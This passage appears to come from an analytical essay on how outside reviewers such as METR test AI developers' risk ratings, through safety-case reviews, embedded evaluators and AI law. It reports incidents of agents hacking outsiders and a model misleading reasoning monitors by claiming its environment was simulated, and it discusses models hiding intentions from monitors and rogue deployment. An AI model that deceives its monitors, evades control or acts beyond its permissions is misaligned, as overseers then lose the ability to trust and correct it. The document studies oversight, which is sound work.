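Logs help only if someone reads them and the reader is not easily misled. According to the same blog, Anthropic's monitoring covered only 0.2% of the kind of traffic in which the cyber incidents occurred. The Mythos 5 run had 1,881 actions, so a 0.2% sample would contain about four of them. Reading every action might not have been enough either. Anthropic later tried new monitors that read a model's reasoning, and they missed this incident because they accepted the model's statements that its environment was simulated.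 Its new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents violating their developers' or users' intentions across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. To estimate how often incidents occur for a safety case, companies would also need to log how many runs they searched and how many had the access that makes an incident possible.

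Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified all three intrusions by the next day. The search was quick, but Anthropic had had no reason to run it in the three months since the earliest intrusion, in April. METR (2026) has since made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents hacked outsiders. If developers ran such searches on a schedule, they could publish a dated count of incidents without waiting for a rival's disclosure.

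## Can third parties test the claims?

Outside reviewers have tested some of the claims behind AI developers' risk ratings, but mostly with evidence the developers agreed to show them. METR has reviewed five of Anthropic's risk arguments since October 2025. It found one inadequate but still agreed with the risk rating. In November 2026, it could not publish most of the evidence it had found most informative. None of the main AI laws in Europe, California or New York requires a developer to state a probability that a third party could test.

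### What a reviewer needs to see

An external reviewer is a person or organization outside the developer that examines the developer's evidence or tests its models. External review includes three tasks that need different kinds of access.

| Task | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the argument | If the evidence is accurate, does the conclusion follow? | The full safety case, including passages withheld from the public |
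| Checking the evidence | Did the tests, training and safeguards happen as the developer describes? | Transcripts, logs, training records and staff |
| Producing new evidence | What would an independent test or search find? | The model, its written reasoning, computing power and often the company's internal systems |

Anthropic's February rating for biological weapons could have passed the first kind of check, because a reviewer who accepted the company's list of unfiltered users could reasonably have accepted the argument. The list omitted contractors, and someone had to compare it with the company's traffic to notice. Testing the model would not have revealed the omission, because the fault was in where the filters ran.

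New evidence is easiest to get about a finished model, since anyone can test it after its release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. A reviewer who wants to test a claim about sabotage inside a company therefore needs to observe how the company operates.

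### The pilot review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. METR read the unredacted report, a critique by another Anthropic team, and sample data from the tests of the model's goals. It also listed the assumptions its judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one.

The list led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. One group of assumptions concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down such intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

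Other checks achieved less. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check whether their accounts matched. By the time it published, it had done only one interview and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies. If one employee in five knew of a serious problem, interviewing one randomly chosen employee would miss it 80% of the time, and interviewing ten would miss it about 11% of the time. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power from earlier models to Opus 4. A developer determined to mislead its reviewer could probably have done so.

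Although METR's summary called the risk only "low", the body of the review agrees with Anthropic's "very low", so METR did endorse the rating.

METR's main disagreement was with the claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR thought that recognising a test, or keeping quiet about a goal, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing anything down. This slightly reduced METR's confidence in the rating. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, largely because Anthropic had improved the report in response.

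Two of METR's recommendations would make later ratings easier to refute. It asked Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. It also asked the company to make more predictions in advance about its models' performance.

Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under a confidentiality agreement and changed nothing. METR also found the redactions to Anthropic's report small, justified and clearly marked, and said that only those about computing power and the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 mattered to its assessment. This helps readers, who can't see for themselves whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or a weak part of the argument.

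### The verdict and the argument

METR reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in its 11 February 2026 version and again after a 3 March revision, and published both reviews. It advises readers to use the first review, which describes the report as METR originally received it. This is good practice because a reviewer's comments help a developer repair its argument, and someone who saw only the review of the revised version would overestimate the developer's own work.

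METR had the unredacted report and could add its own evidence, including its measurement of the model's time horizon and preliminary results from several unreleased tests. It endorsed the rating but thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments.

In May 2026 METR was much more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. Its objections to the staff survey included the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no".

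With one answer missing from the survey of 16 people, 15 remain. Even if all 15 had said no, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar staff who would say yes would be 18%. That bound accounts only for chance in who was surveyed. It doesn't account for METR's more serious concern, that staff may misjudge what the model can do.

METR also objected that the argument focused on full automation. AI could greatly speed up research before it replaced the researchers, and that speedup could also contribute to a catastrophe.

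METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report. This evidence was METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated research in an important field. If METR had relied only on Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. The headline "METR agrees with Anthropic" would therefore have been accurate but misleading, because people who read only the headline would have thought that the safety argument had passed.

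The next review was narrower. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight. They based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, so they could check the reasoning but not the accuracy of the underlying evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text.

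A veto can distort the public record even if a company rarely uses it. Suppose reviewers disagree with four ratings out of ten and the company blocks two of those four reviews. The public then sees eight reviews, two of which disagree, so the rate of disagreement appears to be 25% instead of 40%. Jurkovic and colleagues' assurance that nothing changed is valuable, but it covers only one review.

### Just under a factor of two

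In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. But a developer that crosses such a threshold without noticing loses some of the time the warning was meant to provide.

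METR had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, which was worded differently from the public one. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

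Both descriptions fit 1.97. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 2%, so the public wording made a distinction that the evidence could not support. Only someone who had seen the private estimate could have known how close it was to the cutoff.

METR published its own study of the same question on the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and drew on about 15 staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR's estimates depend heavily on the method.

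| Basis of the estimate | Speed of improvement compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

These figures are for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it is unclear how far they apply to open-ended work.

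The overall judgement also drew on evidence that the public can't see. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was allowed to describe where redactions mattered, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

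METR wrote that, as a result, readers were left relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

That is a better reason for withholding evidence than embarrassment, and it may well be true. If the risk being assessed is that AI research accelerates out of control, publishing evidence that shows how to accelerate it would add to the risk. But the same reason applies to almost any strong evidence about acceleration, so outsiders can expect to see the least of the most informative evidence. A critic who thinks the right figure is 1.3 can dispute METR's choice of benchmarks, but not the unpublished evidence that persuaded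 METR to settle on 2.

### Tests that the reviewers chose

Anthropic defined the claim in all five reviews. But METR chose its own question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. METR assessed the risk of "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company run without the company's permission or control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

The companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and examine non-public evidence about how well agents were controlled. METR grouped its findings by means (what harmful actions the agents could take), motive (why they might try) and opportunity (whether they would have the chance). It wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control over the conclusions. METR states that none of the redacted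 information was important to those conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the public report.

A developer writing its own safety case can leave out the pathway it is least prepared for. Asking four companies the same question guards against this. However, the exercise covered a single month, and developers replaced several of their best models within the following six months. A similar assessment would have to be repeated regularly to support a claim about the models in use today.

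Government institutes can also produce new evidence. AISI's July test of Mythos 5 contributed to a higher risk rating within weeks. AISI does not depend on developers for money, but it needs their cooperation to test a model before release.

Testing biological claims requires specialists. Anthropic works with SecureBio, a non-profit that helped create the Virology Capabilities Test. An organization like this can measure whether a model gives expert-level advice, but it would need a different kind of access to discover that a filter was off for a whole group of users.

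### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team on 15 October. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks and can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain kinds of sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

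Anthropic's reason for the arrangement is that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety. Some of that material could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see it and then publish "evidence and reasoned conclusions".

The main benefit of giving reviewers an employee's access is that they no longer have to know what to ask for. In the pilot, METR sent questions and waited for answers. A reviewer with that access might notice that a group of users is missing from a list, or read an internal discussion about a monitor that keeps breaking, without having suspected either problem.

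It is less clear that the arrangement will let the public see more. METR's November study began two months earlier, under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Limiting redactions to particular categories is an improvement in principle, but the details Anthropic removed in November because they could help competitors seem similar to the computing and training information it still considers too sensitive to publish.

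OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access in September, but the programme that followed is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. The terms of two of the pilots appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

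| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Limits on publication | Redaction of certain sensitive information | Redaction of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redaction of non-public information, and no results on internal-only models |

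The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, because the attack on Hugging Face came mainly from a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. If Transluce found similar behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board committee that oversees safety, which will receive the full report, but it could not tell the public. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

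Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the restrictions on talking to employees and the lack of access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

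Still, the claims that Apollo will assess are unusually testable. One is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers' control during internal use. A single confirmed attempt would refute this, whereas no single event short of catastrophe would clearly refute a claim that risk is "very low". To confirm that no attempts occurred, Apollo would need to know how much internal use it had searched and how often its search would catch a real attempt.

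METR's planned work at OpenAI comes closest to an independent search. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. Mowshowitz quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample from versions of the model saved during training. However, OpenAI chose the run, so a finding of no misaligned behaviour would not extend to other runs.

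### Who checks METR?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR isn't independent of Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. That comparison makes the AI arrangement look stronger than it is, because a bank can't remove its supervisors.

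METR itself has disclosed much of the evidence about its independence. It says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. In METR's favour, it runs on donations, has a conflict-of-interest policy and took no payment from Anthropic for the November study. It did accept free use of the models, mostly for data analysis. Under Anthropic's own standard, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it.

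The objection about staff has some force. Two and a half people for eleven weeks is about six months of one person's work, which is not much for judging how fast a leading AI company is progressing. The team of six now at Anthropic is larger, but it has to follow training, monitoring, security and internal use, all of which change constantly.

METR's record is mixed evidence of its independence. It has told Anthropic that an argument was inadequate and that a threshold might already have been crossed, and a reviewer beholden to Anthropic would be unlikely to publish such criticism. But METR also agreed with the overall rating in October 2025 and in March, May and November 2026. The ratings could have been right, or METR could be reluctant to reject them.

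A reviewer's agreement is stronger evidence if the reviewer rarely accepts wrong ratings. Suppose METR accepts 95% of correct ratings and 20% of wrong ones. Its agreement would raise the chance that a rating is correct from 50% to 83%. If it accepted 70% of wrong ratings, its agreement would raise the chance only to 58%. Nobody knows how often any AI evaluator accepts wrong ratings. Giving reviewers practice safety cases with planted errors could provide an estimate, much as a developer can plant fake attacks to test its monitors.

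More reviewers would help only if they can examine the evidence independently. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests let a second team check the first team's results rather than take them on trust.

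### Evidence or verdicts

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are talking about auditing and verification before the science can support them. Financial auditors check accounts against settled rules, but there are no such rules for the risk of losing control of AI, and no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but their training may just have taught the models to do well on those tests.

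If this is right, a reviewer can only give an expert opinion, not certify a claim as an auditor can. Other experts might reject that opinion if they saw the same material. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, because a field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on judgements that outsiders can't examine.

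In the November study, METR's team did not all agree on the factor of two, and both METR and Anthropic researchers were very unsure how to combine the evidence. A redacted table would matter less if the field had settled methods, because readers would at least know how the reviewer had used it to reach a conclusion.

Full publication isn't realistic for every kind of evidence. A transcript that shows how to make a pathogen more dangerous should stay private, and Anthropic's concern that publication would help competitors go faster deserves some weight. But developers could publish the number of monitored sessions, the number of attempts planted to test the monitors, and the share that the monitors caught. These figures would reveal little about how to train a model, and they would let outsiders recalculate a bound instead of accepting the developer's conclusion. Developers could also release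 some training data later, when competitors would no longer gain much from it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm, define an acceptable level of risk, and report their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. They must also use independent external evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator.

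This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a probability claim. But the Code allows qualitative estimates as well as numbers, so a developer can comply by using a word such as "unlikely". The reports go to the regulator, and the public may see only a summary.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must say how far third parties were involved, but they don't have to involve any. They also have to send the state regular summaries of the risk from internal use and report serious safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by the scale of harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident. It also requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", but doesn't specify how probable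 a risk must be to count as material.

Another California bill, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and developers of certified models would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injury or damage. The private bodies might have demanded numerical claims, but that version of the bill did not require them to.

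New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also requires frameworks and disclosures without specifying how developers should state a probability.

The companies' voluntary pledges go further. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep this promise without making its claims more precise, because the promise is about who examines the evidence.

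SB 53 may discourage precision. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. If a developer publishes "below one in 1,000", a prosecutor can compare that figure with the developer's internal estimates. Publishing "very low" is less risky because it is harder to prove false.
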